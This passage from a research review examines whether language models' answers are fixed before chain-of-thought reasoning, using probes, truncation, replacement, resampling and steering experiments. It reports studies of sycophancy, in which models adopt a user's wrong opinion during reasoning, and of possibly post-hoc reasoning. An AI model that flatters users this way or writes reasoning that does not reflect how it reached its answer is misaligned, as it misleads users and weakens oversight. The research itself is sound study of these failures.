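Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, used the tuned lens to test whether a model's agreement with a user is already determined when the model begins to reason. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. At each layer, they took the score of the answer the model gave when the user stated no opinion and subtracted the score of the answer that matched the user's opinion.

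At the first output token, the final layer already favoured the answer that matched the opinion. It did so less strongly when the prompt asked for reasoning, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign that the instruction alone reduces sycophancy. But a model that reasons first doesn't start with an answer letter, so the difference between two letters' scores may be less informative at that token.

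They then divided the reasoning into ten equal parts and grouped the questions by the model's answers with and without reasoning:

| Agreed with the opinion | Lean during the reasoning |
|---|---|
| With and without reasoning | Towards the opinion, and growing |
| Only without reasoning | Towards the opinion at first, then away from it |
| Only with reasoning | Away from the opinion at first, then towards it |
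| Never | Away from the opinion throughout |

Feng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy develops during reasoning and is not fixed by the prompt. At the start of the curves for the two middle groups of questions, the average lean was toward the side opposite the final answer, so the initial lean can't have fixed the answer in all of those cases. The ends of the curves are no evidence for the conclusion, because Feng and colleagues sorted the questions by final answer.

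The answers also changed. On questions it had first answered correctly, Llama adopted a user's wrong opinion 50.5% of the time without reasoning and 25.1% with reasoning. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning raised the rate from 8.1% to 17.2%.

### What is left for the last forward pass

Once the reasoning is complete, the model needs only one more forward pass to give a one-token answer. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, prove a theorem about this step. They call a computation shallow if its depth, the number of operations that must follow one another, doesn't grow with the length of the input. A forward pass is shallow in this sense because it has a fixed number of layers. For any transformer, the theorem states that

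accuracy of the model ≤ best accuracy of a shallow computation that receives the question and the finished reasoning.

The model's last pass is a shallow computation, so if a problem needs more sequential steps than any shallow computation can perform, the written reasoning must contain the remaining steps.

For such problems, a late-layer rise in the last pass can't show where the model solved the problem, and may show only where it looks up the result. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), probes for the answer improved gradually from layer to layer in a model trained to answer directly. In a model that wrote its reasoning first, the answer was decodable at every layer once the reasoning was in the context.

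A shallow computation can still include many steps. He et al. trained small transformers to multiply sequences of elements from a mathematical group, a task in which each product depends on the one before. Without writing anything down, a four-layer model tracked about 30 multiplications in a single pass, and an eight-layer model about 110. The last pass could therefore complete several unwritten steps, and the theorem doesn't imply that it only copies. The theorem also doesn't establish when the answer first became available, which for an easy question could be before the reasoning starts.

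On hard problems, the written text seems to matter most. He and colleagues cut off Qwen3 32B's reasoning on problems from the AIME maths competition and forced an answer:

| Reasoning kept | Text already contains the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15.8% | 13.3% |
| 50% | 38.3% | 33.3% |
| 75% | 68.3% | 60.0% |

The answer was already in the text slightly more often than the model was right, so there is little evidence that the model had computed answers before writing them. The boundary that Scalena and colleagues found may similarly be the sentence that first states the answer. An investigator should check where the answer first appears in the text before describing later text as performative.

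### Separating a lean from a commitment

An early lean is a preference that later text could still reverse. A commitment is one that it could not. Predicting the final answer before the reasoning starts doesn't distinguish them, because the later text may never challenge the early preference. Suppose that two models favour B, and an investigator replaces their reasoning with an argument for D:

| Share of B answers | Model with a lean | Committed model |
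|---|---|---|
| Forced before the reasoning | 90% | 90% |
| After the model's own reasoning | 90% | 90% |
| After reasoning that supports D | 15% | 88% |

A probe before the reasoning would do equally well on both.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran this kind of test on five models. One task was to spot anachronisms in sentences about history. Probes at the last token before the reasoning predicted the final answer almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.988 to 1.000. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But on the anachronism task, reasoning that contained a mistake and pointed to the other answer changed more than half the answers in every model. Cox and colleagues call the early preference a "pre-committed answer", but note that whether text can override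 it is a separate question. By the test above, the early preference often did not determine the final answer.

Replacement text needs to be chosen carefully, because the answer may stay the same only because the text is unlike anything the model would write, or change only because the model follows whatever the prompt supplies. Resampling from the same point avoids both problems, since the model generates all the alternatives itself. Bogdan and colleagues treat the answer as fixed once more than 98% of continuations agree. The continuations could still agree only because none of them raises a good counterargument, so it is worth reporting the results of both replacement and resampling.

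Steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states, seems to offer a more direct test. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues could often predict, before the reasoning began, whether a model would call an external tool. Steering along the direction used for this prediction reversed 7–79% of decisions, depending on the model and task. Cox and colleagues also reversed many answers by steering, but they added the vector at every generated token, including those of the answer. They acknowledge that part of the effect may come from steering the answer tokens directly. Changing only the state before the reasoning would avoid this problem. If the answer then changes when the model writes new reasoning but not when the original reasoning is kept, the early state affects the answer through the reasoning text.

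Macar and colleagues did something similar using only prompts. A model reasoned about 40 multiple-choice questions after a hint from a professor, and they moved the first part of that reasoning to a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. Some increase was inevitable because they had chosen examples that ended in the hinted answer, but the gradual rise suggests that the hint influenced many small choices. The same method would work for a user's opinion. One would swap the reasoning between a plain prompt and a prompt containing the opinion, then force an answer in both cases. If the answers follow the reasoning, the opinion acted mainly through the text, and if they follow the prompt, the answer was determined before the model began to write.
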